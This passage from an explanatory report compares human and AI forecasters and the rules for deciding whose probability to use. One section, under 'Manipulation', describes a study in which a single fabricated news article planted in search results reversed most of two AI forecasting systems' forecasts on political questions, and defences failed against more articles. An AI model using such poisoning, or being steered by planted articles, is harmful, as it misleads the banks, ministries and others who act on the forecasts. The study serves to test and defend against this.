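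*Predictably Unpredictable?* found the opposite for new products at Canyon, a bicycle maker. Canyon upgrades its bicycles every season, so it has no sales history for the ones it is forecasting. Machine learning with purely statistical inputs cut the error by 24% compared with judgment alone, and adding the experts' forecasts cut it by a further 14%. At Canyon, a formula decided how much weight the experts' forecasts got, whereas at the consumer goods company the experts changed the forecast themselves. That may explain the opposite results, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

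*Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) describes a recommendation, from research on predicting how long operations will take, to give the algorithm the human's adjustment for private information instead of the human's whole forecast. The adjustment contains mainly what the algorithm can't know, while the whole forecast also includes the person's errors about ordinary cases, which the algorithm handles better.

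Planners could also write down the reason for each change. *Against your better judgment?*, which surveyed 149 forecasters and studied four organisations closely, found that many companies would forecast better if they limited adjustments, required written justifications and checked the results. With a written reason, planners can ask whether the model already had that information.

### Setting the probability and updating it

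Once the evidence is gathered, a person or a model has to turn it into a numerical forecast. Bosse and colleagues tested this step separately from the research. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 using research that GPT-5 had gathered, while GPT-5 itself scored 0.149 (lower is better), so a different model can make better use of research than the one that gathered it. The experiment didn't test whether a person could do the same. De Neufville thinks AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much and miss connections, but adds that people do too. The best human and AI forecasters are about equally accurate overall, so neither is the obvious choice for this step, and who approves the final number is a separate decision.

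There is hardly any evidence on whether people or models are better at updating, and no published experiment seems to have compared them at revising forecasts over weeks or months. Good Judgment offers one example. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, futures traders bet heavily that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. The company's superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and the Fed raised rates again. Good Judgment argues that an AI that relies on market trackers would have moved with the market. The argument is plausible, but the company picked the example, and forecasters who react little to news will do badly when it changes the outlook.

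Models are well suited to repetitive work. At $8 a run, an organisation could repeat a forecast every day for 90 days for $720. The same model gives slightly different answers each time, so some of the changes would be noise. A person might therefore look only at large changes and ask what caused them. This division of labor is sensible in theory, but nobody seems to have tested it.

### Explaining the forecast

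A bare probability is hard to act on. de Neufville argues that decision makers also need to know why something is likely and what would change its likelihood, and that a model can answer such questions more cheaply than a panel of human forecasters can. For example, the forecast about colds included four obstacles, among them the more than 200 viruses involved and the lack of routine monitoring that could show whether colds had halved. Astral Codex Ten predicts that the public will accept a figure like 11% more readily from a machine than from a person, because people already expect machines to be precise.

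These are opinions, and the experimental evidence gives reason for caution. Berger and colleagues found that explanations were associated with worse team results in studies where people never learned whether the AI had been right. A fluent explanation of a wrong forecast may do more harm than the number alone. Good Judgment uses AI to write reports but keeps people involved in all its client work, which at least means that someone who can be questioned has read the explanation.

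### Conditional and causal questions

The answer to a conditional question, such as how likely Y is if X happens, is the probability of both divided by the probability of X. AI forecasters did badly on conditional questions in 2025, and Alexander, who spoke to the Forecasting Research Institute's staff, had the impression that the models didn't entirely understand the concept. The staff expect gradual improvement and would not guess whether current models are better than an average smart person. They were preparing a new test in November 2026.

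Decision makers usually want to know whether X would cause Y, which a conditional forecast doesn't tell them. Suppose an economy has a 40% chance of being bad at the time of an election. The opposition wins 70% of the time in a bad economy and 40% in a good one. Whoever wins, a bad economy has a 60% chance of staying bad the next year, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad. An accurate conditional forecast gives a 42% chance of a bad economy the year after an opposition win and 30% after a government win. The election has no effect on the economy in this example, but the opposition looks harmful because a bad economy both helps it win and tends to last.

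The remedy is to hold common causes fixed. In this case, the difference between the parties disappears when the forecasts assume the same economy at the time of the election. A forecaster can do the same for other common causes, but ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations. No person would forecast them all, though a model could at greater expense. Alexander reports that at least one company already does something like this, and that no study has measured how well it works. The method also depends on listing the right factors, and people who know the situation may think of one that the model leaves out.

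Causal forecasts are hard to check because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. The institute's solution is *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and play on many times to see the effect. Results from a game may not carry over to politics, but they could show whether models can distinguish the two kinds of question.

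Users need to say which kind of conditional question they mean, because only they can say whether they control the condition. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* recommends its causal tool when the user controls the condition, such as how much to fund a project.

### Forecasts of AI itself

According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though some experts he consulted disagree that there is a problem. He also writes that AI experts, including many from his own community, have predicted AI's course better than superforecasters have. If so, specialists are more useful than skilled generalists on these questions.

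The claim that some events lie outside what AI forecasters are good at is hard to apply fairly. Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the US and China to slow AI, enforced by checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. He supports that cause and set the forecasts aside, saying that AI forecasters are not good at predicting such events. He may be right, but he named no fact that the models lacked, and he admitted to doing what he expected others to do when a forecast went against their views.

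### One question, divided

Suppose an aid organisation wants to know whether a border crossing, closed for three months, will reopen by March 31. The logistics manager needs loaded trucks to get through, so she defines "reopen" as commercial freight crossing on five days in a row. The model drafts the resolution rule and checks that the customs authority publishes daily traffic figures.

The model then finds 40 comparable closures, 12 of which ended within the next 90 days, a base rate of 30%. The organisation's regional analyst objects that this closure is different because it followed an attack. That is public knowledge, so she doesn't override the estimate. She asks the model to count only closures that followed attacks, and the rate hardly changes. The model reads official announcements on both sides of the border, finds that talks are due in February, and estimates a 35% chance.

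One of the organisation's drivers has also told the analyst that customs officers are back at their posts and technicians are testing the freight scanner. Nobody has published this. She estimates that she would get such a report before 60% of reopenings and in 15% of cases where the crossing stayed shut, so it multiplies the odds by four, from 35:65 to 140:65, which is a probability of 68%. If drivers' reports are often mistaken, and she would hear the same thing in 30% of cases where the crossing stayed shut, the odds only double and the probability is 52%.

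A forecaster's feeling that the minister is bluffing would not justify changing the model's forecast unless she had a record of being right about such things. A newspaper story that the model has already cited would not justify a change either.

From then on, the model repeats its forecast every day and the driver reports once a week. The manager may also ask whether paying for a new scanner would help, which is a causal question. Donors may pay for scanners mainly where a reopening is already close, so a high reopening rate at crossings with donated scanners would be weak evidence that scanners help.

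The note to the director includes both figures, 35% from public sources and 68% with the driver's report, with an explanation that the whole difference depends on one witness. The organisation keeps both on file. If the unadjusted forecasts have better Brier scores over many questions, its local reports are less useful than its analysts think.

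## Who should give the final forecast?

The director of the aid organisation now has two probabilities that the border crossing will reopen, 35% from public sources and 68% with the driver's report added, and has to decide whether to move the trucks. Choosing the organisation's forecast is a separate decision from choosing how to act on it, so a model can have the final say on the forecast while a person keeps the final say on the trucks.

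### The probability and the action

Byun and Wilder analyse the decision to fund a project that costs c and pays 1 if it succeeds. The project is worth funding only if its probability of success is at least c. The same reasoning applies to the trucks. Suppose that moving them to the border costs $20,000 whatever happens, and that having them there saves $50,000 if the crossing reopens. Moving them pays off on average at any probability above 20/50, or 40%, so the director should wait at 35% and move them at 68%. If having them there would save $100,000, the cutoff falls to 20%, and the director should move them on either forecast without needing to settle which is right.

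The cutoff depends on money and on things without a price, such as how bad it is for patients to wait another week for medicine. Being good at forecasting doesn't give a person or a model special authority to weigh these. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, makes the same distinction for algorithms in courts and banks. An algorithm that estimates a defendant's risk makes a prediction, while one that recommends release also applies someone's view of how much risk is acceptable.

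Mixing a forecast with a decision about how much to stock can ruin the forecast. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) explain that one retailer's planners seemed so bad at raising sales forecasts because many of them weren't estimating likely sales. If the software forecast 500 units, they might enter 550, because that would cover all but the most extreme demand. Ordering 550 could be sensible, but the company called the number a forecast, so other managers could mistake it for the most likely level of sales. The company also hadn't worked out what risk of running out was acceptable. Fildes and Goodwin advise companies to forecast the most likely demand first, then adjust for the costs of over- and under-forecasting.

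An analyst who raises the forecast probability of a coup from 20% to 40% because missing one would be embarrassing is making a mistake. The higher number may get the embassy to prepare, but lowering the cutoff for preparing would do the same without distorting the forecast.

### Five rules for the probability

The table lists five rules for deciding whose probability to use. The accuracy condition is what must be true for a rule to be at least as accurate as using the AI's forecast unchanged.

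| Rule | Accuracy condition | Human work per question | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides after seeing the AI's forecast | The person knows something the AI doesn't, and gives their own view a small enough weight | One full forecast | The person clings to their own number, or copies the AI's |
| The AI decides | None, since this is the benchmark | None | Nobody catches a false report or a missing fact |
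| A formula averages both with fixed weights | Human and AI errors differ enough, and the weights are roughly right | One independent forecast | The weights go out of date, and decisive knowledge gets diluted |
| The AI decides unless a person records a reason to override it | Overrides improve the score on the questions they change | One review, plus a note for each override | People override too often, or stop reading carefully |
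| A second person settles disagreements | The AI isn't much better than the people, and their errors differ | One or two judgments | Two people outvote a better AI |

Under the first rule, the person can give the AI more weight on some questions than on others, which no fixed formula does. But people usually move less than halfway toward a model's forecast, even when the model is much better than they are. In Foresight's *When and How Should Statistical Forecasts be Judgmentally Adjusted?*, the psychologist Nigel Harvey recommends averaging human and statistical forecasts instead of using judgment to combine them. He adds that adjusting a statistical forecast works better than revising one's own in light of the statistics.

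Letting the AI decide is by far the cheapest option. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, whereas an AI forecast costs a few dollars and takes minutes.

A fixed average requires no discussion, only a forecast from a person who hasn't seen the AI's. It does badly in "broken leg" cases, where the person has decisive information that the AI lacks. If the AI says 90% and that person says 2%, equal weights give 46%. With a weight of 14% on the person, which was the best weight for the weaker human forecaster in the earlier example, the average is 78%, so the decisive information barely changes the forecast. An override rule handles this case well, but it risks letting people act on information that is far from decisive.

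### The case for the formula

Psychologists were arguing about who should make the final prediction long before language models existed. They distinguish clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the evidence in their head, from mechanical prediction, in which a formula, table or program combines the evidence the same way every time. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Burgess, who had counted how many of 21 favourable factors applied to each of 3,000 parolees. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, much worse at predicting who would fail, and left many cases undecided.

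Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of expert judgment with mechanical prediction in a 1954 book, and Dawes, Faust and Meehl restated the case for mechanical prediction in 1989. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) summarised 136 studies on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. It counted a study as favouring one side only if the gap was about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly even and 8 favoured the expert. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a fuller report of the same review by Grove, Zald and colleagues, puts the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10%.

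The experts did worse than the formula on average, even though in most of the studies they had all the information it used and more. In no study did the formula have more information than the experts. The eight studies that favoured experts had no subject or type of expert in common, and experience and training made little difference. These results weaken the case for giving a person the final say because people have extra information. People often do have it, but on average these experts didn't use it well enough to outperform the formula.

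Some clinicians said there was no need to argue over whether clinical judgment or equations predict better, because they used both. Grove and Meehl replied that if the equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the committee can't both admit and reject him. They are right that the committee must choose one action, but a forecasting team can average two probabilities.

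Other clinicians said that the results didn't apply to them. Grove and Meehl replied that if only one or two clinicians in a hundred beat the formula, anyone who claims to be one of them needs a track record to show it. Superforecasters and Metaculus's Pros have such records, at least against other people. Most office staff don't, so the old findings apply more strongly to them.

A language model differs somewhat from the formulas that won those comparisons. Grove and Meehl count a method as mechanical only if its predictions are exactly reproducible, and the same model can give different answers to the same question. Companies also replace their models every few months. A fixed procedure that runs a stored model several times and takes the median comes much closer to meeting Grove and Meehl's standard.

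People also keep a substantial role under their argument. A formula may take a skilled clinician's rating as an input, so an expert can supply the observation while the formula sets its weight. For the border crossing, the analyst would report what the driver saw and how reliable he has been, and a fixed procedure would update the 35%.

### Overriding with a written reason

Under an override rule, the team's average Brier score is

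team's score = AI's score − f × g

where f is the share of questions that people override and g is the average improvement on those questions. If the AI scores 0.110 and people override 5% of its forecasts, improving each by 0.10 on average, the team scores 0.105. If they override half of them and make each 0.02 worse, the team scores 0.120. Good overrides are rare enough that they barely change the average, though they may matter a great deal on the questions concerned.

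When people are free to override software forecasts, they do so far too often. At the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin studied, planners changed 75% of the software's forecasts on average, and 91% at the food manufacturer. The pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. A consultant told the researchers that people at such meetings change more of the forecasts they see early on, then accept the later ones once they feel they have done enough. Excluding the retailer, the changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. If planners had only been allowed to lower forecasts, the reduction would have been more than 20 points. That comparison uses hindsight, and few companies could adopt such a rule, but it shows that bad overrides cancelled much of the benefit of the good ones.

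Small changes to the procedure can help people make better use of statistical forecasts. *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000) reports an experiment that tested three. Making the statistical forecast the default, so that people had to ask explicitly to change it, improved both their use of the forecasts and their accuracy. So did requiring them to record a reason for any change. Asking them for the size of their adjustment instead of a revised forecast was less successful.

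Requiring a written reason for each adjustment is a weak filter on its own, because people can find a reason for almost anything. Fildes and Goodwin retell an example from December 2003, when news broke of Saddam Hussein's capture. US government bond prices rose, then fell half an hour later, and Bloomberg News used the capture to explain both movements. Companies also keep poor records. In a survey, 69% of respondents said they recorded the reasons for their adjustments, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

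The reason therefore has to be one that somebody can check later, such as "the driver saw technicians testing the scanner on Tuesday" rather than "the mood has shifted." The team also has to keep the AI's original forecast so that it can calculate g.

Records of overrides matter because some people override much better than others. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. When overruling it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to striking events, although the researchers call the evidence for this suggestive. An organisation that could identify the people who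 improve on its algorithm would do well to let only them override it, but someone who overrides twenty forecasts a year builds up a record slowly.

People do catch some of a tool's errors. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied workers who screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. A technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores, and the workers were less likely to follow those scores, although nobody had told them which ones were wrong. The finding is encouraging, but these workers handled the cases themselves, unlike reviewers who read a finished forecast.

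Better AI can make reviewers worse. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters who worked with a low-quality AI learned to work with it and improved, mainly because of the more experienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua concludes that people and AI together may need a weaker AI to get the best result, depending on the people. A forecasting team should not choose a worse model for that reason alone, since the aim is a good forecast. But a reviewer who agrees with the AI on 95 questions out of 100 has little reason to read the next one closely, and an override rule depends on someone reading it.

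### Sending disagreements to a second person

*The hybrid confirmation tree* tests a rule that needs neither track records nor estimated weights:

1. One person and the AI each give a yes-or-no answer independently.
2. If they agree, that answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person answers, and that answer is final.

One rule gives the same answer as a majority vote of two people and the AI, but consults the second person only when the first disagrees with the AI. At least one person therefore always approves the result.

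Let pH be the chance that a person is right and pM the chance that the AI is right, and suppose that all their errors are independent. The tree is right if the first person and the AI are both right, if both people are right and the AI is wrong, or if the first person is wrong and the other two are right:

tree's accuracy = pH·pM + pH·(1 − pM)·pH + (1 − pH)·pM·pH

The first person always answers, and the second answers only after a disagreement, so the average number of human judgments is

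tree's cost = 2 − [pH·pM + (1 − pH)·(1 − pM)]

If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 75%, the three terms of the accuracy formula are 52.5%, 12.25% and 15.75%, which add up to 80.5%. The first person and the AI agree 60% of the time, so the tree uses 1.40 human judgments per question. If three people vote instead, and the third answers only when the first two disagree, the group is right 78.4% of the time and uses 2.42 judgments. The tree is 2.1 points more accurate than the vote and uses 42% fewer human judgments. It is 5.5 points more accurate than the AI alone.

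The tree's lead over the AI disappears as the AI improves. The tree's accuracy simplifies to pH² + 2·pH·(1 − pH)·pM. The two people's answer wins if they would agree, and the AI's answer wins if they would not. The AI alone is therefore better once it is more reliable than two people who agree. If people are right 70% of the time, two independent people who agree are right 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) of the time, or about 84.5%. If the AI's accuracy is above that level, the second person is more likely to overrule a correct AI than a mistaken one. The crossover is at about 69% if people are right 60% of the time, and about 94% if they are right 80%.

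These figures assume independent errors, which is too generous. *The hybrid confirmation tree* relaxes this assumption using Cohen's kappa, which measures how much more often two decision makers agree than their accuracy alone would produce. Kappa is 0 for independent answers and 1 for identical ones. In the model, the AI and the second person each copy the first person's answer some of the time and otherwise answer independently, with the copying rate set to produce the chosen kappa. The table applies the model to the same example, assuming the same kappa between two people as between a person and the AI.

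| Kappa | Tree | Three people voting | AI alone | Human judgments in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.5% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 1.40 |
| 0.3 | 75.7% | 74.1% | 75.0% | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 73.3% | 72.1% | 75.0% | 1.20 |

At a kappa of 0.3, the AI is right in 84% of cases when the first person is right but only 55% when the first person is wrong. For the second person, the figures are 79% and 49%. The AI and the second person have become less useful when the first person needs correcting, and the tree has lost most of its lead over the AI. The tree and the AI are level at 0.35, and the AI alone is better beyond that. The tree still beats the human vote throughout.

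The researchers then applied the rule to six existing datasets in which people and a machine had answered the same questions.

| Data | Cases | People | Tree's lead over three people voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images from a dermatoscope | 100 | 157 | 10.4 points |
| Skin cancer, ordinary photographs | 100 | 145 | 8.5 points |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 points |
| Whether a defendant is arrested again | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 points |
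| Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | 10.4 points |
| ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | 4.5 points |

The tree beat the human vote on all six datasets while using 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, and it even beat votes among 15 people. But it was less accurate than the machine alone on every one, including the arrest data, where the machine was only slightly better than the average person. The result on each dataset matched the prediction of the model with correlated errors.

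The last two rows are the geopolitical ones, and both used machines weaker than current AI. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the machine was the ensemble of statistical models that had done best in the contest. ForecastBench tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a June 2024 model that had seen the market prices, against members of the public recruited online. Today's AI forecasters are much further ahead of the public, so the same test would probably favour the AI alone by more. A team of Pros is a better candidate for the tree, since Pros are about as accurate as the best bots. If two people and an AI were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, the tree would be right about 90% of the time. In practice their errors would overlap, which would reduce the gain, and nobody seems to have run the test.

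The reanalysis also combined answers that people had given separately, so no one in it acted as a tiebreaker. A second person who knows that a colleague and the AI disagree might defer to one of them instead of making the independent judgment that the rule requires.

The tree is a crude way to produce probabilities, since even 49% and 51% count as a disagreement that needs another person. It is better suited to yes-or-no decisions about what to do. The director could ask two colleagues and the model whether the trucks should go, with the model voting yes whenever its probability is above the 40% cutoff. The organisation can also move that cutoff, depending on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. At 0% the model always votes yes, so the trucks go if either person says yes, while at 100% it always votes no, so they go only if both people say yes.

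### Accountability

The comparisons so far mostly favour using the AI's forecast unless there is a strong reason to change it, at least when the people involved aren't top forecasters. Most arguments for human control concern things other than accuracy. *The hybrid confirmation tree* defends its rule, despite its losses to the machines, because people trust human decisions more when the consequences are serious. It adds that laws such as the EU's AI Act require transparency and somebody who is accountable. If a hospital or a ministry can't lawfully or credibly let a machine decide, the tree should be compared with groups of people, which it outperformed.

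Having a person sign off on the forecast doesn't guarantee much accountability, however. Albright studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases. Recommendations to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. This suggests that judges felt safer being lenient when they could blame the algorithm if a case went wrong. The weather forecasters Snellman described had a similar incentive to follow the computer in the 1970s.

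It also makes more sense to hold the director accountable for the action than for the probability. The director can answer for sending the trucks, for the cutoff and for relying on a forecaster with a known record. Having the director adjust the 35% as well adds nothing to that responsibility, and poor adjustments make the decision worse.

### Manipulation

There is stronger evidence for the concern about manipulation. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested what happens when someone publishes a single fake news article to change an AI's forecast. The attacker knows the question but has no access to the model or its searches. The targets included close copies of two leading systems, Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system. These copies searched an archive of real news with the fake article added.

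Both systems forecast well partly because they search widely, and they found the fake article in about 90% of runs. On political questions, the article reversed 63% of the AIA system's opposing forecasts and 74% of the Grok system's. A genuine article in the same position changed forecasts only a third as often, so most of the effect came from the invented event. The models couldn't distinguish the fake from real news. When asked whether a passage was fabricated, they labelled the fake article as fabricated, but also nearly half of the genuine news.

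Average accuracy barely changed because the attacker's guess was sometimes right, so the fake article helped about as often as it hurt. Users therefore can't conclude from a good Brier record that nobody is steering the forecasts. The strongest combination of technical defences stopped four fake articles but not sixteen, and on days without an attack it changed 29% of the system's decisions and discarded 39% of the genuine news.

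A person with the right to override the forecast could help here. The AIA system has a supervising model that reviews the other models' forecasts, and it flagged the weak sourcing but had no rule for acting on it. A human reviewer could have a rule that if a forecast depends on a report no second outlet confirms, they phone somebody or set the report aside. People could then record and check the reason for an override. Zhang and Stadie attacked only AI systems, though, so their study doesn't show that people are harder to fool. They note that fraudulent financial news was moving prices before language models were involved.

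The argument is about accuracy, but it applies only to questions where somebody gains from a wrong answer. Benchmarks contain few such questions, but banks, ministries and armies face them regularly.

### Rare events and sparse data

Good Judgment gives several reasons for keeping people involved in its client work. In July 2026 the company wrote that it hadn't found language models equal to its superforecasters in that work, though it described the sample as small. It also argues that benchmarks leave out much of what its forecasters do, including choosing the right question. Its chief executive, Warren Hatch, told the New York Times that "machines are backward looking by definition" when data are sparse and conditions are changing, and that people will keep a place in those situations.

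These claims are about accuracy, so evidence could settle them, but so far it is thin on both sides. In Wilson's latest results, the Pros and the bots are nearly level, but on questions that close within days. People, like AI, have only the past to learn from, so the useful question is whether they notice sooner when the past is no longer a good guide. Good Judgment cites superforecasters' steadiness after Silicon Valley Bank failed as a success, but they were correctly judging that little had changed, which doesn't show that they notice change sooner.

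Forecasters' records are also hardest to check on unprecedented events, because there are so few of them. Grove and Meehl looked for areas where experts reliably beat formulas and found none, although their studies covered recurring cases such as patients and parolees and hardly apply to the outbreak of a war. Anyone who overrides the model because an event is unprecedented should therefore have to name the fact the model lacks, as for any other override.

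### Reasons, and what forecasting does for people

Decision makers need reasons as well as probabilities. A model can write an explanation, so the need for reasons favours having a person set the probability only when the decision maker has to question someone who has seen the evidence first-hand.

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economist Tim Harford accepts that AI forecasters are now impressive, but he worries that people often make predictions to shape the future as well as to describe it, and that some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems (Harford, 2026). He quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who observes that the only certain forecast of a person's whereabouts is one you enforce. Accuracy scores don't protect against forecasts that influence events. If a widely trusted system gave a bank a high chance of failing, and the bank failed because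 depositors fled in response, the forecast would get an excellent Brier score. That is a reason to care about who owns the system and who sees its forecasts first, and having an analyst approve each forecast wouldn't solve the problem.

Harford's other concern is that organisations may lose the benefits of the forecasting process. Someone who has a language model write an essay misses the thinking that goes into drafting it, and an organisation that buys its forecasts may miss the discussion that brings its experts and decision makers together. He cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation. People can get these benefits without having the final say if they make their own forecasts, argue about them and compare them with the AI's, while the organisation acts on whichever forecasts have the better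 record.

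## How should the division of labor change as models improve?

A better track record is a good reason to prefer one forecaster, but when a company replaces its model, the existing record describes the old model's performance. A division of labor that suited last year's model can leave the team less accurate than the new model alone.

### The weight that should have fallen

Suppose a team gives a human forecast and an AI forecast equal weight. The human's errors have a typical size of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the AI's, and neither figure changes. The AI's errors shrink with each new model. The formula for the best weight then gives these error variances:

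| AI's error size | Best human weight | AI alone | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 29% | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

With equal weights, the team's error variance falls with every model, from 0.75 to 0.44, so a manager who tracks only the team's score sees steady progress. But by the time the AI's error size has fallen to 0.6, the AI alone is more accurate than the team, and at 0.5 the team's error variance is nearly twice the AI's.

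The human's best weight could fall faster than this if human and AI errors also became more correlated. If the correlation rose to 0.6 by the time the AI's error size fell to 0.6, the human's best weight would already be zero.

Human forecasts also take time to produce. At an error size of 0.6, giving human forecasts their best weight cuts the error variance by only about 1%. A team should therefore stop collecting independent human forecasts on such questions before their best weight reaches zero, and have the forecasters look for facts the model can't find.

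Many offices use general chatbots, so they will face this change later than forecasting companies. Alexander expected chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026. An office that set its weights on human and AI forecasts in 2025 will probably need to change them.

### When a better model makes a worse team

After a model is updated, a team can recalculate a formula's weights, but the update can also make wrong what people have learned about where the model tends to fail. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and she keeps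 trusting its predictions for them.

The researchers tested the idea with a game in which Amazon Mechanical Turk workers decided whether objects on a screen were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could also pay for a certain answer and break even. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its advice earned nothing on average. Players could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

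After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the accuracy of the AI, Marvin, to 85%. For one group, the new version made no new kinds of error. It might now fail only on small blue squares, for example. For another group, it failed on some objects that the old version had got right. The first group did better than players whose Marvin never changed, but the second did worse than those players despite having a more accurate AI.

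The payoffs made this result likely. A player who knew exactly when to trust Marvin would earn 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Accepting bad advice on one object in 80 would cancel that gain. Misplaced trust does less harm in most forecasting, where a person who moves partway toward a poor forecast loses only some accuracy. The effect of an update is therefore probably smaller there.

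Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. They trained pairs of models on real data about reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans, using 200 examples for the first model and 5,000 for the second. The second model was better every time, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, so in the worst case it was wrong on 60% of the cases the first model had got right. This was a large increase in training data, so an ordinary update may cause less disruption.

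A developer can reduce the problem by penalising new errors during training. In these tests, the developer could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy much more. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020), fitting the update to individual users improved the trade-off by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users. Most forecasting teams rent their models and can't retrain them, but they can find out where a new version differs from the old one.

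No published study seems to have repeated the game with language models. Forecasters also get much slower feedback than the players did. They probably have a vaguer sense of where their model fails, which leaves them less to unlearn, but they would need months to learn the new pattern of failures.

Adjustments that improved older models' forecasts can make a better model's forecasts worse. The top bots of 2024 gave probabilities that were too high, so it made sense for users to lower them, for instance from 29% to 12%. Doing the same to a well-calibrated model's 29% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.17², or about 0.03.

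### How people stopped mattering in computer chess

Chess has a longer history of people working with improving machines. In freestyle chess, players can use any computer help they like, and a person working with chess programs, or engines, is called a centaur. Centaurs did better than engines playing alone at the main freestyle tournaments, held between 2005 and 2008, according to *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014). ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* reported that in one of these tournaments, three grandmasters with computers and human helpers knocked out opponents that were mostly computers.

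The centaurs' moves were less clearly better. University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers alone from the same years. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the same move as Stockfish, but slightly fewer than half of the top places for smallest average error. Stockfish is an imperfect judge because it spent much less time on each move than the players had.

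By 2014 the centaurs' lead was small. After 18 of the 29 rounds of that year's Freestyle Battle, they had won 24 games against engines playing alone, lost 13 and drawn 59. If every decisive game had been a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would have happened about one time in ten. The centaurs had also played White, which has the advantage of moving first, in 54 of the 96 games. With equal numbers of games as White and Black, they would have scored about 54% of the points. Against one private engine running on powerful hardware, they only broke even. A centaur still won the tournament, with 20.5 points from 29 games, according to *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014).

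Nickel's account of one game suggests that people were still contributing by comparing engines. A player missed a winning move because several engines had rated it as a draw. His opponent, who was running a different engine, Komodo, saw the move while waiting. Comparing engines was one of the centaurs' main advantages, but software can also do it.

The later evidence comes from correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers. The table shows how many games in four world championship finals had a winner. The figures for the 32nd final exclude one player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games and one win that came from a clerical error.

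| Final | Source | Games | Games with a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24th, 2009 to 2012 | ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* | 136 | 35, including 3 by default |
| 27th | *27th Correspondence World Championship Tournament* | 136 | 16 |
| 32nd, 2020 to 2022 | The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) | 120 | 1 |
| 33rd, 2022 to 2025 | Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* | 136 | 10, all because a player died |

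Ten people shared the 33rd title. No engine played alone in these finals, so the results aren't direct evidence that people added nothing. Good play by both sides also tends to produce a draw, so even a useful human contribution would seldom show in the results. But if players' own choices had still mattered much, the better players should have won some games.

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023), who won the 32nd final, describes a game from 2017. He won it with a move that he had prepared before play began and that the engines of the time had overlooked. He says such wins became so rare because of neural-network engines, which had taken over in the two years before he wrote. The table suggests a more gradual decline, since the share of games with a winner had already halved by the 27th final.

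*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same people across ordinary, centaur and engine chess tournaments. Skill at working with engines was unrelated, or even negatively related, to traditional chess skill. An organisation that picks its best unaided forecasters to supervise a model may therefore be picking the wrong people.

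A chess engine has access to the whole board, but a forecasting model can lack facts that people know. For example, a driver may have seen technicians testing a freight scanner at the border. The human contribution is therefore likely to shrink, as it did in chess, on questions that can be answered from public information, but it could last much longer where people supply unpublished facts.

### How many questions a retest takes

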